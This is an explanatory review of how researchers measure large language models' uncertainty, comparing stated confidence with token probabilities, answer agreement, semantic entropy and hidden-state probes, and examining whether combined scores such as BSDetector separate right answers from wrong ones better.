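# Combining what a language model says about its uncertainty with implicit measures of it

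## What are stated and implicit signals of uncertainty?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. It writes just as fluently when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, so a wrong answer usually reads much like a right one. People who build on such models therefore want a number with each answer that indicates how far to trust it. Producing these numbers is the work of a field called uncertainty quantification. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is, and its reply is its *stated confidence* (most papers call it verbalised confidence). Or they can compute an *implicit signal*, a measure of uncertainty taken from the model's outputs or internals without asking the model how sure it is. A *combined score* is one number computed from stated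 confidence and at least one implicit signal.

A model asked how confident it is can report high confidence in a wrong answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, said when asked that it was "100% confident", and was wrong. Implicit signals have weaknesses too, and the case for combining them with stated confidence rests on the hope that their weaknesses differ.

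### Asking the model

The simplest format is to ask the model for a number along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models this way. Each multiple-choice question came with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100 and an explanation that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. An older variant is to put examples in the prompt for the model to continue. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) shows one such prompt, which lists small sums with answers and percentages, including 877 + 47 = 924 at 59%.

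Other formats have the model judge its answer in a separate step. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a measure called P(True). The model proposes an answer, then receives a prompt asking whether that answer is true, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True". P(True) is a hybrid of stated and implicit signals, because the model has to be asked for a judgment but the score is a token probability that never appears in the text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a version that needs only text, in which the model sees its earlier answer in a new chat session and states how likely it is to be correct.

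A model's confidence in an answer depends a good deal on how the second pass presents it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same answers in two prompts that differed only in whether the answer appeared in the model's turn or the user's. Every model was more confident when the answer appeared in its own turn. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for a verbal scale.

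A prompt can also ask for several guesses with a probability for each, on the theory that a model will be less confident in its top guess after listing alternatives. Another option, which Xiong and colleagues used in one of their prompts, is to ask for confidence in each step of a solution and multiply the results. Five steps at 95% each then give 77% for the whole solution.

Finally, a model can express uncertainty with hedging words. These suit ordinary conversation, but they have to be converted to numbers before they can be used in a calculation, and the conversion is imprecise. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests language models in a similar way, requiring a number between 0 and 100 for each of eleven expressions from "impossible" to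 "certain". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided open-ended wording by offering seven labels from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1. That spacing is the researchers' convention, and calibration figures for verbal confidence depend partly on it.

### Measuring without asking

The signals a researcher can measure depend on how much access the model's owner allows. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box access (text only), gray-box access (text plus some extra information, typically token probabilities) and white-box access (the network's internal activity, which generally requires running the model oneself).

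*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigned to the words or digits it produced. For a whole answer, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, an answer of five tokens scores 0.77 and one of twenty tokens scores 0.36. To remove this effect, researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Converted back to a probability, the average is 0.95 for both answers. Even then, the score measures how likely the wording is, rather than whether the claim is true. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last but the claim is false. A model that is certain of a fact may also divide its probability among several phrasings of it, which lowers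 the probability of each.

*Answer agreement*, which many papers call self-consistency, needs only the model's text, not token probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to vary, and measures the share of samples that give the same answer. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the benefit levels off (Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13). Each sample takes more computation with a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

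Agreement is easy to count when answers are letters or numbers and awkward when they are sentences. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out in its fullest form, handles sentences by grouping them first. The procedure samples a set of answers, normally ten. A language model then checks pairs of them for entailment, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Writing p(c) for the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

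H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In the full version, p(c) comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A "discrete" version uses the fraction of samples that fell into the group, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. The grouping can be wrong. In one of their examples, the procedure separated answers giving the exact date of a product launch from an answer giving only the year, so it measured uncertainty where there was arguably none.

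A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates a quantity from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes to predict the next token. To train the probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) stored the hidden state from one answer to each question, sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy of those ten and labelled it high or low. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the stored hidden state. Unlike probes for correctness, these probes can be trained on questions without known answers. Once trained, they need only one generation. Kossen and colleagues also tried using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Their probes carried over to new tasks better than probes for correctness did, but performed worse than the sampling methods they approximate.

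| Signal | Access | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, word or list of guesses | Text | A few tokens |
| Second pass with a stated reply | Text | One more call |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more short call |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Answer agreement | Text | One full answer per extra sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text (discrete version) or token probabilities | Five to ten times the computation, including the repeated samples |
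| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none, after training |

Because semantic entropy takes a lot of compute, researchers have developed probes and estimates that take less, including the Bayesian estimate in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025).

### One question, five samples

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose we sample five answers to this question, and four mean G12C, each in different words, while one means G12D. Suppose also that the model, when asked, states a confidence of 95%.

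Answer agreement is 4/5, or 0.80. The groups have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the discrete semantic entropy is

H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.

With five samples, the entropy ranges from 0, when all agree in meaning, to ln 5 = 1.61, when all differ. Without the grouping step, the five wordings would count as five different answers and the entropy would be at its maximum. Unlike agreement, entropy also depends on how the samples outside the majority are split. If three samples agree and the other two share a different answer, agreement is 0.60 and entropy is 0.67. If the other two also differ from each other, agreement is still 0.60 but entropy rises to 0.95.

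The stated 95% and the measured 80% differ by 15 points, but this gap means little with only five samples. An answer that the model gives 95% of the time would still meet at least one dissenter in 23% of sets of five. A difference in ranking matters more in practice. If all five samples agreed on a second question and the model stated 90%, the sotorasib answer would have the higher stated confidence but the lower agreement. A user with time to check only one answer would check the sotorasib answer if they went by agreement, and the other if they went by stated confidence.

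### Scoring the signals

*Discrimination* is the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, and entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69.

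*Abstention* means declining to answer because the answer is too likely to be wrong, and *coverage* is the share of questions the system answers. If a system declines whenever the score is below 0.75, it answers two of the five questions above and gets both right. Coverage falls to 40%, and the system withholds one correct answer (the one at 0.6) along with the two wrong ones. If the threshold is 0.65 instead, coverage is 60% and one of the three answers is wrong. Only the order of the scores matters here, provided that the threshold can take any value.

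*Calibration* concerns the size of the numbers. A score is well calibrated if, among all the answers with score p, a share p are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|.

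The result depends somewhat on where the bins lie, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank models by the Brier score, which needs no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Xiong and colleagues report that GPT-4, reasoning step by step through a set of school mathematics problems, was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because every right answer had the same score as every wrong one. A threshold on that score can only accept all the answers or reject them all. If the model had stated 93.6% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the score would have been just as useless for sorting answers.

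A model can also be poorly calibrated but still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the same model states 64% for each right answer and 62% for each wrong one. Both values fall into one bin of width ten percentage points, where the average score is about 0.64 and the accuracy is 0.936, so the ECE is 0.30. Yet accepting only answers scored above 63% removes every error at a coverage of 93.6%. A less clear-cut example comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The probabilities were far too high, but the model tended to give higher ones to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

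Rescaling confidence scores using questions with known answers can correct inflated scores, but it cannot make them rank correct answers above incorrect ones if they didn't already. An improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) alone is therefore weak evidence that a signal will help a system decide when to abstain.

### How far stated numbers run high

Stated confidence is typically too high. Xiong and colleagues tested five models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on eight datasets and found that most stated values were between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five, similar to how people express confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but average AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose only from 0.51 to 0.63.

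Some newer models are also overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers. Its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated in the easier of the two conditions. Models also varied on ConfidenceBench, where ECE ran from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. The benchmark probably made it easier for models to state low confidence than it is in ordinary use, because a quarter of its questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, and the prompt told the models which number stands for a guess.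 Overconfidence is common, but its size depends on the model and the task.

Token probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. They tend to be well calibrated in models that have only learned to predict text, but the later training that turns these models into assistants makes calibration worse. Across the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, that training and the chat format together raised ECE by an average of 15.8 percentage points, even though accuracy improved. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that an earlier generation of assistants had better calibrated stated confidence than token probabilities, often with half the ECE.

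That is not a general rule. In chat format, all six of the newer models had a higher ECE with stated percentages than with P(True). For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.41 with stated percentages and 0.11 with P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question. Three of the four are always wrong, so this is a severe test for a model that tends to judge any option correct.

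### Reliability and honesty

This work has two aims. One is *reliability*, meaning that the system as a whole should give its users fewer wrong answers. The other is *honesty*, here in the narrow sense that the model's words should match its own uncertainty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, divide honesty into self-knowledge, which is recognising what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying this faithfully. The corresponding quantity is *faithfulness*, the match between the uncertainty a model expresses and the uncertainty researchers measure in it. Calibration instead compares the stated number with the facts.

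In the sotorasib example, the answer is right, so a reliable system should pass it on. But the stated confidence of 95% is somewhat unfaithful if the model would give a different answer one time in five. In the reverse case, a model gives the same answer in 60% of samples and states 60% confidence, but is right on only 30% of such questions. Its stated confidence matches its measured uncertainty but will mislead anyone who acts on it.

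A hidden score can therefore make a system more reliable without making its stated confidence more honest. Suppose a company computes answer agreement and withholds every answer that scores below 0.6. Its users see fewer errors, but the model has not changed, and an answer that scores 0.6 may still include the words "I'm 95% sure". The system has information about its uncertainty that the user never sees. Farquhar and colleagues make a related point about the models themselves, which they say "just don't know they know what they don't know". To make the stated confidence more honest, developers have to feed the score back into the answer or train the model to express it, and then test whether the stated confidence has moved closer to what the samples or the hidden states indicate.

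## Do the two kinds of signal carry different information?

A combined score can beat its better component only if the other component adds information about whether the answer is right. If stated confidence just repeated what the token probabilities already indicate, averaging the two would not help. Stated confidence could also differ from the token probabilities without helping to spot errors, for example if it reflected the topic of the question or how willing the model is to answer.

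The most detailed evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured both signals in the same models on the same questions, then tested how well each predicted the models' decisions to abstain.

### The four-phase abstention study

The study covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of them a reasoning model. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and gave each one four options. A language model wrote the wrong options, some close to the right answer and some far from it. (A question about the winner of an engineering award included "Golden Gate".)

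In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and used 1,000 other questions to rescale it so that it roughly matched accuracy. In a separate pass, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers had not yet mentioned abstention, so neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

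The second phase repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right, compared with 63.7% of all questions in the first phase. Abstention rates across the four models ran from 27% to 82%. To explain which questions a model declined, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty).

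Here σ converts any number into a probability, confidence is the rescaled token probability from the first phase, and difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. With confidence as the only predictor, β_C was −4.87 for GPT-4o. When the chance of abstaining is near 50%, a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowers it by about 12 percentage points. A fuller regression added difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, and features of the question's wording. In that regression, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, roughly ten times that of any other predictor.

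In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states as it ran, a technique called activation steering. They built the vector from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight, subtracting the second group's average hidden state from the first's. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. Adding the vector at full strength cut the abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting the vector raised the rate to 66.5%.

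This is good evidence that the vector affects abstention, but weaker evidence that confidence does. The researchers built the vector from the gap between the probabilities of answering and abstaining, so one would largely expect it to change abstention. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers. But the model picks the option with the highest probability, so this shift is almost the same as the change in abstention it is meant to explain. Steering also had little effect on accuracy, which fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% on the answered questions as coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%.

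In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Gemma rarely abstained under the wording that worked for the other models, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. For GPT-4o, adding first-phase confidence to a regression that already contained the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. (Pseudo-R² measures how much better a regression fits than one with no predictors; zero means no better.) Confidence and the threshold had similar standardised effects, 1.09 and 1.03. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its token probability was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

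### What stated confidence adds

All these results use token probability as the measure of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues then added stated confidence to the second-phase regressions. The last two columns below give the rise in pseudo-R² for predicting abstention from adding each signal to a regression that already contains the other signal and the control variables.

| Model | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | AUROC for correctness, token probability | Gain from adding stated confidence | Gain from adding token probability |
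|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

In all four models, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still improved the prediction of abstention. In two of the models, it improved that prediction more than token probability did. The pattern held in the fourth phase, although the gain for DeepSeek shrank to 0.002. The two signals had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.43, so they overlap but are far from interchangeable.

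Some features of the design limit what this result shows. The second-phase prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option. A model that abstained may have concluded that none of the options was right, rather than been unsure which one was. The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which is hard to model. The four remaining models all abstain fairly readily, so the result may not hold for models that rarely do. The difficulty control also came from GPT-4o even when the regression concerned another model. Gemma's own difficulty scores correlated only 0.44 with GPT-4o's, so some of what stated confidence appears to add for Gemma may be difficulty that the control missed.

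### Is the extra information about truth?

The abstention study shows that stated confidence helps predict what a model will do. But models don't abstain on exactly the questions they would get wrong, so this doesn't show that stated confidence would improve a combined score for predicting errors. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured abstention and correctness separately. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to commit to it, which meant showing it to a fictitious user, or to replace it with "I don't know". For each signal, Kumaran computed one AUROC for predicting this decision and another for predicting whether the answer was correct.

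In all eight combinations of four non-reasoning models and two question sets, stated confidence on a ten-label scale predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. The difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. For token probability, the median difference was 0.02.

This gap alone does not show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 60%, stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however well or badly it predicts correctness. Stated confidence could therefore be only a noisy estimate of correctness and still produce a large gap.

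Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence the part that a linear function of token probability could predict, and tested what was left. If stated confidence contained further evidence about the truth, the remainder should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is chance. It did predict the decision to commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Token probability still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69, after the part that stated confidence could predict was removed. In regressions on correctness that included every signal, the stated measures contributed a median of 2% of the explained variance on their own.

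If this is right, a linear combination of stated confidence and token probability should detect these models' errors barely better than token probability alone, even though the two signals clearly differ. The combination would better predict whether a model will stick to its answer, but that is of little use to someone who wants fewer wrong answers.

The result leaves some room for doubt, because the method uses token probability as a stand-in for all the evidence about correctness and removes only the linear relationship. The remainder's AUROC for correctness also varied from 0.40 to 0.58, so stated confidence may have added something useful in a few of the combinations. Commitment was also related to correctness, since in all eight combinations the models abstained more often on their wrong answers than on their right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Finally, the result concerns only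 token probability, so stated confidence could still add something to answer agreement, which measures uncertainty in a different way.

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four benchmarks and again found that stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations. But token probability did much worse relative to stated confidence than it had in other models. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its chain of thought has usually determined that answer, so the probability of the answer token is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. For these models, Kumaran removed the effects of both token probability and correctness from stated confidence. This isolates the part related to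 commitment, but it doesn't show how much stated confidence adds to token probability as a predictor of correctness. The case for combining the two may well be stronger for reasoning models than for the models that most of this evidence covers.

### What the hidden states contain

One explanation for these results is that a model forms its confidence separately from the probabilities that determine its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it. According to Cacioli's summary of this work in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model computes its confidence automatically while answering, stores it in the hidden states next to the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The stored information explains variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

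Kumaran examined the same position, immediately after the answer, in Gemma 4 31B. A probe on these hidden states predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later commit to the answer, although the prompt had not yet mentioned abstention. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about commitment appeared along with the answer. Kumaran also found that steering the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction independent of token probability changed how often it abstained. This makes it less likely that the link between stated confidence and commitment is only a correlation.

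*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why commitment should be so much easier to detect than correctness. Refusing to answer is the model's decision, so the hidden states that produce the decision must encode it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic. They argue that models represent how likely they are to be right but don't use this information when stating their confidence. They trained two linear probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one to predict how often the model answered a question correctly across 50 attempts and the other to predict its stated confidence. Both worked fairly well on new questions, explaining 55% and 85% of the variance respectively.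 But the probes' directions in the hidden states were almost perpendicular. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The probes are therefore about as unrelated as chance would make them. Miao and Ungar checked this by extracting ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets.

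Perpendicular probes can still produce correlated scores. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. These probes are perpendicular, but if the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, the scores will too. Miao and Ungar's two probes also came from different prompts, one asking the model to solve the problem and the other asking it to rate its confidence without solving it. When they compared the average hidden states of high and low cases instead of using probes, the similarity under the confidence prompt rose to 0.26. So we can't infer from the geometry how much combining the scores would help.

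When the prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were largely opposed, with a similarity of −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the effect seems to come from the request rather than the reasoning. The prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

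*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) interprets stated confidence as a readout of uncertainty spread through the model's hidden states, and suggests that calibration training improves the final step from hidden states to words. On this view, stated confidence draws on the same information as the hidden states but reflects it only poorly.

### Does a probe make stated confidence superfluous?

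If the hidden states contain everything that goes into stated confidence, a developer with access to them might have no reason to ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They trained probes on the hidden state just before Gemma 3 27B gave its answer, and these explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token probability. Adding either measure to the hidden state as a predictor explained less than 0.3 percentage points more of the variance in the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation".

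This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. The probe left 61% of the variance in stated confidence unexplained, so a developer using it could not fully recover the confidence the model would state when asked. More importantly, the hidden states held more information about whether the model would abstain than about whether its answer was correct. A probe for correctness peaked at an AUROC of 0.59, no better than token probability, while the same hidden states predicted abstention well beyond what both confidence measures could explain. In the later study of Gemma 4, the correctness probe reached 0.66, roughly what Kumaran got by combining token probability with two forms of stated confidence.

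Other experiments show larger advantages for probes. Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions without answer options. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, because the model gave near-maximum confidence for almost every answer. Probes scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the best linear probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains tested. It also found that probes were better calibrated when they used hidden states from after the solution rather than before it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models. A probe at the boundary between the chain of thought and the answer had a far lower ECE than stated confidence, including on benchmarks it had not been trained on.

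Comparisons of ECE favour the probe because it is trained on questions with known answers, while the model's stated confidence gets no such correction. Kumaran and colleagues found that rescaling stated confidence on 1,000 questions with known answers cut its ECE from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032 in all four models, without changing its AUROC. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with four signals computed from the model's outputs, after rescaling all six. The linear probe had the best Brier score, at 0.184, but the best output signal was nearly as good, at 0.187, and the other probe did worse than two of the output signals.

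A probe can also score well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about a particular answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the hidden state improved the prediction of correctness over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when comparing answers across questions. But the hidden states could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do.

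The problem that affects stated confidence can also affect a probe. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe for truthfulness on the first turn of a conversation and applied it unchanged after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. A probe meant to detect truth may therefore partly track the model's commitment to an answer, and combining it with stated confidence could then count the same information twice.

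To find out whether stated confidence adds anything to a probe, researchers would need to predict correctness from the probe alone, add stated confidence, and check whether AUROC improves on new questions. None of the results above come from this test. Kumaran and colleagues' figure of less than 0.3 points is about predicting one confidence measure from the other, and the other experiments compare probes with stated confidence instead of combining them. Even if the test showed that a good probe makes it unnecessary to ask the model for its confidence, this would help only people who can access the hidden states.

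## Does combining the signals separate right answers from wrong ones better?

Adding a second signal can raise AUROC, leave it unchanged or lower it. The effect depends on how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones, how correlated the two are, and how much weight each gets.

### When a sum beats its parts

The following figures are original calculations from a standard statistical model, not experimental results. Suppose a signal's scores for right answers follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and its scores for wrong answers follow another of the same width. Rescale each signal so that this width, the standard deviation, is 1. The *separation* of a signal is then the distance between its average score for right answers and its average score for wrong ones. Call the separations of the two signals d₁ and d₂, and let r be the correlation between the signals among answers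 of the same kind, for example among right answers only. The best weighted sum of the two has a separation d, where

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²).

A signal with separation d has

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Two equally good signals, each with a separation of 0.8, each have an AUROC of 0.71. If they are uncorrelated, their best sum has an AUROC of 0.79. At a correlation of 0.5 the sum has an AUROC of 0.74, and at 0.9 it has only 0.72, which would hardly justify adding a second signal.

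A weaker signal may add nothing to a stronger one, even if it predicts correctness by itself. If d₂ = r·d₁, the formula gives d = d₁. Suppose token probability has a separation of 1, stated confidence has a separation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.5. Stated confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.64, but token probability already contains everything it indicates about correctness. This is roughly what Kumaran found in non-reasoning models.

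Finding the best weights takes questions with known answers, so many researchers fix the weights in advance, often at equal values. An equal-weight sum of the rescaled signals has a separation of (d₁ + d₂)/√(2 + 2r). It beats the stronger signal only if

d₂/d₁ > √(2 + 2r) − 1.

For an equal-weight average to beat the stronger signal alone, the weaker signal must therefore have at least 41% of the stronger one's separation if the two are uncorrelated, 73% at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% at 0.9. With d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0.2 and r = 0.5, averaging lowers AUROC from 0.76 to 0.69. For GPT-4o in the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 and token probability 0.75, so stated confidence had about 19% of token probability's separation. Under the same assumptions, an equal-weight average would have been worse than token probability alone even if the two were uncorrelated.

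Stated confidence clusters at a few round numbers, and agreement among five samples can take only a handful of values, so real scores don't follow bell curves. The bell-curve model is therefore more useful for predicting whether a combination will help than how much it will help.

### Early combined scores

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduced BSDetector, a combined score that needs only a model's text. The model first answers the question at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from its choice of words. It then answers five more times at temperature 1, with a prompt that asks for a step-by-step explanation before the answer. A much smaller language model estimates the probability that each of these five answers contradicts the original. Each answer's similarity score is 0.8 times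 the probability of no contradiction plus 0.2 times an exact-match term, which is 1 if the answer is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. The average of the five scores is the agreement term, O.

For the stated term, S, the model sees its original answer and chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure". A follow-up prompt asks whether it is really sure and has it choose again. The choices count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and S is their average. The combined score is

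C = βO + (1 − β)S, with β = 0.7.

Chen and Mueller advise using a larger β the more one trusts the model's assessment of itself. This advice is backwards because β multiplies the agreement term, not the self-assessment.

They tested the score on two OpenAI models and four question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), SVAMP (simpler arithmetic problems), CSQA (common sense) and TriviaQA (trivia). The table gives the AUROC of each score.

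| Questions | Model | Self-assessment only | Samples only | Token probability | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.521 | 0.614 | 0.647 | 0.867 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.831 | 0.660 | – | 0.951 |
| CSQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.490 | 0.743 |
| CSQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.506 | 0.583 | – | 0.769 |
| SVAMP | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.619 | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.936 |
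| SVAMP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.839 | 0.671 | – | 0.927 |
| TriviaQA | Text-Davinci-003 | 0.653 | 0.769 | 0.708 | 0.828 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.655 | 0.689 | – | 0.817 |

BSDetector comes first in every row, often by a wide margin. But the "samples only" baseline lacks the step-by-step prompt and the exact-match term as well as the self-assessment, so we can't tell from the table how much the combination contributed.

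A further test by Chen and Mueller suggests that much of BSDetector's advantage came from the step-by-step prompt. Without it, BSDetector's AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K fell from 0.951 to 0.837, close to the 0.831 for self-assessment alone, so agreement among ordinary samples added almost nothing on these problems. On the other three sets, BSDetector without the step-by-step prompt still beat the better of its two baselines by 0.04 to 0.10. Some of that margin probably came from the exact-match term, which raised the full score's AUROC from 0.727 to 0.769 on CSQA and from 0.794 to 0.817 on TriviaQA.

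The comparison lacks a control that uses only agreement among the step-by-step samples, without self-assessment. This matters because the model gave its original answer without the step-by-step prompt. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved 28% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 80% when it reasoned step by step. BSDetector's agreement term therefore compares a direct answer with five answers from a more accurate method. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it is closer to checking an answer against better ones than to measuring the model's uncertainty. For Text-Davinci-003 on GSM8K, self-assessment was close to chance at 0.521, so most of the rise to 0.867 must have come from the samples.

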